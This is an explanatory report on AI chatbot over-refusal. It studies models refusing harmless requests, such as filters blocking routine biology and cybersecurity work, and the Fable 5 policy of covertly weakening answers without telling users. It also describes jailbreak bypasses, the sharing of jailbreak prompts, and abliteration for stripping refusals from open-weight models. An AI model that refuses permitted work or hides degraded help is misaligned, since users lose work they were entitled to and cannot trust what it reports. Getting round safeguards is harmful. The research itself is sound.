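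In Weidener and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at 12 harmless protein-design questions. It also refused all 15 plainly dangerous requests in a separate set, but so did xAI's Grok 4.20, which had the best J of the 19 models, at 0.787. Such heavy blocking was evidently not necessary to stop those requests. The J values are more debatable, because they count refusals of questions about toxins and dangerous pathogens as correct, and some of those questions had a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues all work for one company and had themselves encountered refusals on tasks they considered routine.

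None of these tests measures how often a chatbot wrongly refuses people in everyday use. Their designers choose prompts that are likely to trigger refusals, whereas most real requests resemble the bread recipe, so the rates on the harder tests are probably much higher than the average user's, though they may be lower than a specialist's. To find the true rate, a company would have to take a random sample of real conversations and have people judge the refusals, ideally including some who know the user's profession. The judges would still disagree about some refusals, especially on political subjects.

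Tests also usually present each prompt alone, whereas a real user may have explained her job three messages earlier, or may reword a refused question and get her answer a minute later. An agent working through a long task is less able to recover because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step can stop the whole process. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2% chance of a false refusal, the task would fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). But false refusals probably cluster in particular tasks, which would leave most tasks unaffected and make a few almost impossible to finish.

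## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was launched with wide filters?

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Over the next two months it loosened the biology filter, tightened the cybersecurity filter and apologised for a restriction it had hidden from users. Most of the figures below are Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

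### The launch on June 9

Anthropic launched one model in two versions. It lifted the cybersecurity filters on Claude Mythos 5 and gave that version to a small group of organisations that protect important software. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

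Developers who built their own products on Fable 5 had to set up this fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model. Otherwise, the request failed and they received only a reason for the refusal.

The biology filter was much broader than those on earlier Claude models, which had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that to be enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Gene therapies use such shells to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 rather than delay the model until a classifier could separate the beneficial uses from the dangerous ones.

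Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the filters were right to trigger, so the share of sessions with a false block was probably lower. But because it is an average over all users, it is of little use for judging how often the filters affected specialists such as biologists.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had set the cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic called these requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the invented table of ten scored requests, this is like choosing a threshold of 50 instead of 75.

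A wide margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a disguise lowers any request's score by 15 points. The fake email from a bank drops from 80 to 65, so a threshold of 75 would let it through but a threshold of 50 would still stop it. The question about cleaning products drops from 55 to 40, which gets it past the threshold of 50, but answering it does no harm. Anthropic argued that most successful jailbreaks would likewise get answers only to requests in the margin, not to the dangerous ones.

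Outside testers had limited success against the filters before launch. In more than 1,000 hours of a paid competition, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### Complaints from specialists

Complaints began within a day. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported similar complaints from others in her field. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that standard cancer terminology was enough to set off the filter, according to *Claude Fable 5* (IlSoftware.it).

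The title *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) suggests that some of the blocked prompts seemed harmless. The greeting itself may not have been the cause. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user did not type can therefore trigger a block. In that case, rewording the message won't help, and a user who doesn't know about these checks can't work out what went wrong.

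These reports are consistent with an average of under 5%, and other users barely noticed the filters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and discussed the launch at length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, had hardly run into the classifiers. But even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

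### The hidden limits

The restriction that drew the angriest reaction affected very few people. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with developing advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Unlike the other filters, this one gave the user no notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage for readers who had missed it.

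Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic planned to reduce the quality of the answers by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity while it ran, or slightly adjusting its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other companies' work on equally risky models that might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected that the developers it most needed to stop would be the most willing to break that rule.

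Critics cited in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) objected to the policy's secrecy and to who benefited from it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open-weight models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

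Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised, telling Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Mowshowitz considered the secrecy a serious mistake, but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want outsiders to use Fable 5 to build advanced models.

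Hiding a limit does have a security advantage, because someone who doesn't know that a filter has caught his request has less reason to reword it. Bishop's login screen similarly withholds which part of a failed login was wrong, but it does show that the login failed. A programmer who gets a poor answer from Fable 5 may spend hours acting on it, and can't tell whether the model is weak at the task or a filter has limited the answer. People the filter never affects can have the same doubt, since they can't know that they are among the other 99.97%.

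The hidden limits therefore failed the 1975 principle in a way that the wide filters did not, because they gave users a false picture of what the system was doing. The wide filters slowed users down and made some answers worse, but they were visible, so users still had a roughly correct picture. The hidden limits rarely applied yet caused a lot of anger, which suggests that people don't judge a safeguard only by how often it gets in their way. This evidence is weak, though, because the limits affected AI researchers, who are unusually likely to complain in public.

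### The bypass and the suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The order barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

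Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the bypass had allowed. It found that Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

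Many security researchers also considered the government's response excessive. CyberScoop reported that Katie Moussouris, who had advised on an international agreement on arms and technology exports, called the controls "heavy handed" and "misguided". She and dozens of other experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". Some security professionals had complained about the filters the week of the launch, but the signatories evidently preferred a filtered model to none.

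The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick described the preceding weeks as work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity.

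When Anthropic announced the new classifier, it acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. By its own account, Anthropic had made the model worse for programmers to block a technique that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. That would be hard to justify on security grounds alone. It makes more sense as part of getting the model back, because Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government on the bypass.

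Users soon complained, largely on Reddit, that the model kept handing routine programming to Opus 4.8, according to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. One user had only asked it to look for unused lines of code. Words such as "unsafe", "vulnerable" and "hook" reportedly set off the filter. "Unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust, so programmers who need that feature can't choose another word.

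*Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that some users also found basic biology questions blocked and thought the model had become worse since June. Anthropic's announcement mentioned no change to the biology filter. The model had been available for only three days before the suspension, so these users may have been encountering the original filter for the first time.

### Loosening the biology filter

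Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in early August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reported that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow and block, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then used the new rules to produce training examples and retrained the classifier.

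The improvement did little for people with the most specialised needs, because Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and has since offered a verification programme for life scientists.

Some of the drop behind the 85% figure could have come from a higher threshold that misses more harmful requests. Anthropic claimed to have built a better classifier and said it had verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification.

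The cybersecurity filter has not loosened to the same extent. Users should still expect "high fallback rates" on routine security work, according to the help page, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1. They can now turn off the automatic switch to an Opus model, so that a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. If they leave the automatic switch on, the conversation stays with the Opus model after a block until they change back. Changing back may trigger another block, because the blocked request is still in the conversation.

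Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks before the model has produced anything. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, and it explains that false positives are lowest in the categories where it does charge. So by its own account, the cybersecurity filter was still producing more false positives than the others more than three months after the launch.

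### Was it right to start wide?

Anthropic argues that it had no precise filter in June, so it could either release the model with a crude one or keep everyone waiting for weeks or months. With a wide filter, most people could use the model immediately, and those who were blocked got an answer from Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had offered the general public until then. A biologist whose every question went to Opus 4.8 was therefore hardly worse off, apart from the interruptions, than if Anthropic had delayed the release.

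The possible mistakes are also very unequal, since a false block gives someone a somewhat worse answer, while Anthropic feared that a single miss in biology could contribute to a catastrophe. A company can correct an overly strict filter later, but it can't take back instructions it has already given to the wrong person. The biology case fits this argument fairly well, because most of the unnecessary blocks on everyday questions lasted about two months, including the suspension.

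The argument is less convincing for cybersecurity, because the filter became stricter in July, before any of the promised loosening, and Anthropic was still predicting high fallback rates months later. Users who tolerate a strict filter because the company calls it temporary need some reason to believe that it will change. A developer who wants to avoid scandal has a reason to tighten the filter after each bypass, while false blocks mostly affect other people.

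Critics also doubt that the filters kept much from attackers. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) argued that much of the model's power came from its harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. He cited a company in Prague that replicated Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness. If attackers can do the same, a strict filter mainly slows people who rely on the official product.

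Luta Security, Moussouris's company, wanted defenders to have broad access as soon as possible. It argued that software contains the same bugs whether or not a model is allowed to look for them, so a filter that stops defenders from finding them leaves them for somebody else to exploit.

Anthropic's own tests give this argument some support. If eight models can all produce the exploit demonstration that caused the suspension, blocking it in Fable 5 protects almost nobody directly. Anthropic answers that the margin is meant to guard more dangerous abilities, and on tests of exploit development the unfiltered model scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Whether the wide filter was worthwhile depends on how many attackers would have reached those abilities through a narrower one, and how many of them could have managed with a cheaper model and a good harness. Nobody has published an estimate of either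 number.

No one appears to have published figures on how many users left Fable 5 because of the filters, or how many tried to get round them. The complaints show that some people were annoyed, but not what they did next. The Amazon bypass doesn't show this either, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that those researchers were customers frustrated by false blocks.

Even weekly user counts for Fable 5 would be hard to interpret. The suspension forced everyone off the model for nearly three weeks, and when it returned, Anthropic planned to charge many subscribers separately for it after July 7. A user who stopped using it in mid-July might have left because of the filter or the extra charge. Anthropic could use its own records to investigate this, for example by checking whether users who were wrongly blocked in their first few days returned less often than users doing similar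 work who were not.

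## Do refusals lead people to jailbreak?

Office workers who found password rules too much trouble wrote their passwords down. Chatbot users may similarly respond to refusals by jailbreaking. A novelist whose request for a murder scene is refused might reword it and, if that fails, search online for a prompt that others have used to get past the filter. If the prompt works, she might keep it for next time. If enough people want such prompts, others will go on writing and sharing them, and people who want something dangerous can use them too.

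This account makes four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbots refuse many people's harmless requests | The share of ordinary users this happens to, with someone other than the user judging whether the request was harmless |
| A refusal makes people try again | A comparison with similar people who made the same request and got an answer |
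| People who meet repeated refusals learn or borrow a bypass | Records that follow the same users for weeks or months |
| Their demand keeps the sharing of bypasses going | Signs that sharing grows when over-refusal rises and shrinks when it falls |

The comparisons are essential because almost anyone who jailbreaks will also get refusals. A student who spends an evening testing a chatbot's limits for fun may be refused a dozen times, but the refusals didn't cause his interest in testing it.

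The evidence for the first claim is mostly users' own reports. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) surveyed 95 people, and 66.3% said a chatbot had refused a request they considered legitimate. Nobody checked whether other people would also have considered those requests legitimate.

### A survey of British users

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked a larger group what they did after a refusal. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week. Grosse and Ebert removed careless and rushed responses and analysed the remaining 906 weekly users.

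Of the 834 participants who answered a question about refusals, 351 (42%) said a chatbot had intentionally refused them at least once. Only these people were asked whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused at first. Of them, 231 said yes, which is about two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal and a quarter of all 906 participants.

Their motives were about equally common: 129 people wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120 were trying to get information they wanted. People could choose more than one motive, and 103 did. Grosse and Ebert added boundary-testing to the questionnaire after volunteers who tried out the first draft suggested it.

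Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as trying to overcome a system's built-in limits. Their question would cover both someone who pasted in an elaborate prompt from the internet and someone who added "it's for a novel" and asked again. One respondent wrote that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book and wanted help with a gory scene. Neither was obviously seeking anything a safeguard should withhold.

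Only the information motive directly fits the claim that people jailbreak because refusals get in their way. The 120 people who chose it make up 13% of the weekly users. An unknown number of them wanted information that the chatbot was right to refuse, as it would be if a man asked how to read his partner's messages.

The survey can't show that refusals caused any of these attempts, because it has no comparable group of people who never met a refusal. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried, and people who rated themselves as good with chatbots were more likely to have tried. But when Grosse and Ebert put these and other traits into one statistical model, it could not predict who would try.

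### What people do after a refusal

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. In one example from a public log, two people asked the model Vicuna for the same violent gangster's speech. The person who got a refusal left, while the one who got the speech continued the conversation.

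Kireyev applied the comparison to 15 models in two large collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He kept only conversations whose opening message was rated at least slightly risky by an automated moderation tool. Some models appeared in two sets of conversations, and in 13 cases he had enough data to estimate precisely how a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message.

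A refusal lowered that chance in seven of the 13 cases, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The one sizeable increase, 8 points for GPT-3.5, came largely from users who kept resubmitting the same prompts, and its margin of error ran from a 6-point fall to a 22-point rise. So people who meet a refusal more often give up on the conversation than keep trying.

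Only 3,046 of about 22,200 refused conversations (14%) continued after the refusal, but the users who did continue tended to persist. Of their next messages that contained text, 58% were retries or rewordings. Another 19.5% used jailbreak-style tactics such as manipulation or threats, compared with 6.5% of messages that followed an answer.

The apparent threefold increase in jailbreaking comes from comparing only the people who stayed, and refusals drive many others away. If we average Kireyev's 13 estimates, weighting each by its number of refusals, about 19% of refused users would have continued if they had got an answer. If 6.5% of those had then tried a jailbreak, there would have been about 1.3 attempts per 100 conversations, compared with about 2.3 after a refusal. On this rough calculation, 100 refusals produce about one extra jailbreak attempt in the next message.

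The real figure could be lower, because the requests that models refused were riskier, and some were already jailbreaks. It could also be higher, because Kireyev's measure counts anyone who opens a new chat to try again as having left. Such retries seem to have been common. In three of the largest sets of conversations, the two prompts in at least three-quarters of the matched pairs came from the same internet address, which suggests that one person sent nearly the same prompt twice.

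Kireyev also warns that both collections come from research-oriented sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. His results are the best evidence here that refusals change what people do, but they concern requests that looked risky. A nurse who is refused an answer to a routine question about overdoses may react differently from someone testing the model.

### How much effort goes into a jailbreak?

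Most jailbreak attempts are not elaborate. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including the two that Kireyev used and others from events at a hacking conference. The study counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the software also rated the chatbot's replies as toxic. By this measure, about 5% of conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

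They then compared about 104,000 of the conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and length. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, although the successful ones were slightly longer. This held even in collections from people who set out to break chatbots.

Because toxicity is a poor indicator of motive, the study may count a user who swears at a chatbot over a spreadsheet as a jailbreaker, but it leaves out a novelist who politely rewords her request. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about how much effort people put into offensive requests and almost none about people with harmless ones.

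A finding by Creo and colleagues counts weakly against the idea that stricter models provoke more jailbreak attempts. In WildChat, the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates, but users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. If the updates had frustrated many people into jailbreaking, users' messages would probably have become more toxic, unless people used polite workarounds that the software missed.

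### Who writes the prompts that others borrow?

A small number of people do much of the sustained work of jailbreaking. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They traced the prompts to 803 accounts, 79% of which had shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept sharing prompts for more than 100 days, and the most prolific of them posted 36 over about eight months.

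The jailbreak prompts people shared were about 1.5 times as long as the ordinary prompts they shared. This is consistent with the finding that most attempts are simple, because people tend to publish the prompts they have worked on. Others can paste a long prompt as easily as a short one, so they need no skill of their own to use an elaborate bypass.

Many people seem to have been at least interested in borrowing jailbreak prompts written by others. A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but the prompts that Shen and colleagues found there came from only 183 accounts. The membership count doesn't show how many people used the prompts or whether members joined because of a refusal.

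The people who wrote jailbreak prompts were clearly responding to safeguards. Shared prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. Members of some Discord groups also asked each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection. But people who wanted harmful content would also have had to rewrite their prompts after an update, so this evidence does not show that over-refusal sustains the sharing. Showing that would require knowing what people who borrowed the prompts wanted them for, and Shen and colleagues did not ask them.

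### Curiosity, play, sex and malice

Curiosity and play are the rival explanations with the most direct support, because people report them as reasons for jailbreaking. In the British survey, respondents gave each reason as often as wanting information. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts resembled ordinary prompts for games and role-play, as would be expected if many of the people who wrote them were playing.

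The Korean dataset *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar impression. It contains 609 screenshots of conversations with the chatbot Luda that users had posted on a fan forum. Luda had the persona of a female college student and became popular in early 2021. Annotators labelled the purpose of each conversation. They found no testing purpose in 300, a technical test in 109, an attempt to draw Luda into social controversies in 70, an attempt to date or "tame" her in 59, hate speech or harassment in 51, and an attempt to get private information in 20.

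None of the labels describes a user trying to get past an unwarranted refusal, so the dataset couldn't have revealed many such users even if they existed. People also post the conversations they find funny or shocking, so a dull exchange in which someone rewords a question about medication is unlikely to appear on a fan forum.

Many users have these motives before a chatbot refuses them anything. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) sorted the users of an earlier chatbot by their reasons for talking to it, and put 16.7% under testing, 16.1% under trolling, and 10.1% each under adult content and abuse. Some people jailbreak chatbots they never chose to use. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) describes social media users who try to trick suspected propaganda bots into revealing themselves, though no refusal has provoked them.

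Sexual content is harder to separate from over-refusal. An adult who bypasses a filter to get an erotic story is reacting to a refusal as the causal account predicts. People disagree about whether the company was right to ban such stories, and therefore about whether the refusal was a mistake.

Surveys are least likely to capture malice as a motive, since few people will admit to it. Malice may be rare but still matter more than the other motives, because one person with a serious plan can do more harm than thousands of bored users. Reducing over-refusal would do little to discourage that person directly. It could help indirectly if harmless users stopped looking for bypasses and fewer people wrote them, but this is the least supported part of the account.

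### An experiment that could separate them

A company could test whether refusals lead people to jailbreak later by randomly varying which users it refuses. It would use requests that its filter blocks but reviewers consider harmless, like many of those in Fable 5's safety margin. For three months, a random half of its users would get answers to these requests, while the other half would still be refused. All other filters would stay the same for both groups, and the company would count how many people in each group tried to jailbreak them.

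It should not count retries of the harmless requests themselves. Someone who gets an answer has nothing to retry, so the more permissive filter would look better automatically. The rival explanations make different predictions about the remaining attempts:

| Main cause of jailbreaking | Expected result of fewer false refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Frustration with refusals | Fewer attempts, with the largest drop among people whose work the old filter often blocked |
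| Curiosity or play | Little change, with many attempts soon after people join or a new model appears |
| Sexual content | Little change unless the company also loosens that filter |
| Malice | Little change in attempts to get dangerous help |

The groups would have to be large, though a popular chatbot would easily have enough users. Suppose 2% of users normally try to jailbreak the other filters within three months, and fewer false refusals would cut this to 1.8%. The company would need about 75,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

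The company would also have to track users who leave. If the stricter filter drives its most frustrated users to another model, the filter could appear to reduce jailbreaking even though the jailbreaking had only moved elsewhere.

Kireyev notes that experiments on refusals are ethically awkward because they can require a company to answer risky requests. An experiment that reduces refusals only for harmless requests avoids most of this problem. Some risk remains, because the filter would temporarily have a smaller safety margin against jailbreaks for half the users. But companies narrow their filters anyway, so Anthropic could release an update like the one to Fable 5's biology filter to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest.

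Researchers could compare demand for bypasses across topics, since no company can randomise the online communities that share them. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in July 2026 and loosened its biology filter in August. If over-refusal drives the demand for bypasses, requests for cybersecurity bypasses in these communities should have risen relative to requests for biology bypasses over those months. Comparing two topics for the same model would also help to rule out excitement about a new release as the explanation.

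## Do refusals send people to less guarded models?

A user whose request is refused can take it to another model instead of rewording it. The leave-or-stay formula predicts that she will switch once false blocks waste more of her time than switching would take. She may still face safeguards, since all the big companies' chatbots refuse some requests. But she could also choose an uncensored model, an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses.

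There is good evidence that people prefer answers to refusals, but much less about where they go when they don't get an answer.

### Votes between two answers

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) used 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* to study how users judge refusals. He kept only conversations with a single prompt, so that each vote was about the models' first answers and not anything the user tried afterwards.

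Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. He distinguished ethical refusals, made because a request seems harmful or inappropriate, from technical ones, made because the model lacks some ability or information. He put answers that gave a warning but still attempted the task in separate categories. The classifier matched his labels on 88% of the answers it had not seen.

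| Type of answer | Share of votes won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical warning, then an attempt | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ties make up much of the remainder. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they can seem moralising, though the voting data don't include people's reasons. Longer ethical refusals won more often than short ones.

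Many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. An automated moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and the others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But even when the tool had flagged the prompt, refusals won only 11% of the time, compared with 7% when it had not. The voter is the person who wanted the answer, so a lost vote doesn't mean the refusal was wrong.

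Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers. After controlling for the models involved and the length of the answers, Pasch estimated that such a refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. A model that refuses at the average rate loses about one point from its win rate (0.027 × 37 ≈ 1), so a visitor with an ordinary mix of prompts has little reason to avoid it. If it refused half of a visitor's prompts, its win rate on those prompts overall would fall by more than 18 points.

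Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, later renamed LMArena, to analyse how refusal policies affect competition between models. They estimated a discrete choice model, a statistical model that infers how much people value an option's features from their choices. It covers users' preference for making risky prompts and their choice of the language model that gives the best response, given that it may refuse.

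Refusals can make a weaker model more useful than a stronger one, as an invented example shows. Suppose an answer from a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, is worth 10 points to the user, an answer from an open-weight model is worth 7, and a refusal is worth nothing. On ordinary prompts, which neither refuses, the closed model is better. On risky prompts, the closed model refuses 40% of the time and the open-weight model 5%. The closed model is then worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 points on average and the open-weight model 7 × 0.95 = 6.65, so users do better with the open-weight model. If a law required both to refuse 40% of risky prompts, the open-weight model's value would drop to 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, and users would again do better with the closed model.

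Kireyev and Vitorino found that closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but also refused more, which let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. They concluded that imposing the same refusal policy on every model could concentrate the market in favour of the closed ones.

### From a vote to a change of service

The market shares that Kireyev and Vitorino analysed are a weak guide to how many customers would actually switch services, because they rest on Chatbot Arena votes. Voters there see both answers on the screen and choose one with a click, which is much easier than changing service. Switching requires time to set up the new service and may mean some loss of quality, as in the leave-or-stay formula. People who spend time comparing chatbots may also be more willing to switch than others.

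Kireyev's study of chat logs comes closer to measuring departures. It found that refusals often make people less likely to send another message, but he points out that this measures people leaving a conversation, not leaving the service. He cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress. Those failures may not have caused the departures, because customers who stayed could have had the same experience.

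The effect also seems to depend on the user. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a general sample of conversations, but by only 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev enriched with risky prompts. If this difference is real, refusals may discourage casual users more than the people they are mainly meant to stop.

Many AI enthusiasts already use more than one assistant, so taking a refused request elsewhere can be easy. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, recruiting them mainly through technology forums on Reddit. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 53% had used at least three.

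When Awan and colleagues asked about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, 26 of 170 responses (15%) concerned censorship, such as over-refusal or blocked creative writing. Only invented facts drew more complaints (38). Most of the censorship complaints were about ChatGPT and Claude.

The survey provides little evidence that these complaints lead people to switch to a more permissive service. Users of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, but only 26 people answered. Six of them (23%) had switched to Grok from another main assistant, about the same share as among Gemini's users. The share among Claude's users was 31%, even though people complained about censorship in Claude too. Awan and colleagues did not ask why people had switched, and the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

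Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, reported that refusals led it to switch models. In July 2026, it was investigating an attack by an autonomous AI system. Its team tried to analyse the logs with leading closed models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

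The team instead ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face reported that its AI-assisted approach did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) noted that the choice of model attracted more attention than the attack.

This is one case, and Hugging Face benefits when open-weight models look useful. It had another reason to prefer a model on its own computers, since the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs never left the company. It moved only one job, and it used the ordinary release of GLM-5.2, not an uncensored version. Still, the defenders were doing urgent, legitimate work, and they had to find another model during an attack because of the safeguards.

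### The supply of uncensored models

A user who runs an open-weight model at home avoids a company's filters, but not the refusals that the developer trained into the model. However, she can often use a version from which other people have already removed those refusals. Some people do this by training the model further on examples that contain no refusals. Others use a method called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it.

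In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study for the AI security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but Garcia and colleagues report that copies persist elsewhere.

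On GitHub, a site for sharing code, Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. They classed 25% of the 1,643 as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, 75% as ambiguous, and none as harmless, but no human checked the classifications. Since 16% of the applications were for processing documents, the ambiguous group may include many that nobody would object to.

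Easier production explains the timing of this growth at least as well as frustration with refusals does. Before November 2025, anyone who wanted to remove a model's refusals needed some knowledge of how language models work. Then a free program called Heretic reduced the job to one command. The number of accounts producing original models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338. Frustration with refusals is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled that winter.

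The number of applications began to grow faster earlier, in mid-2025. Garcia and colleagues link this to the growth of Ollama, a program that lets people download and run a model with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, is used in 30% of them, which Garcia and colleagues attribute mainly to its default place in Ollama's catalogue.

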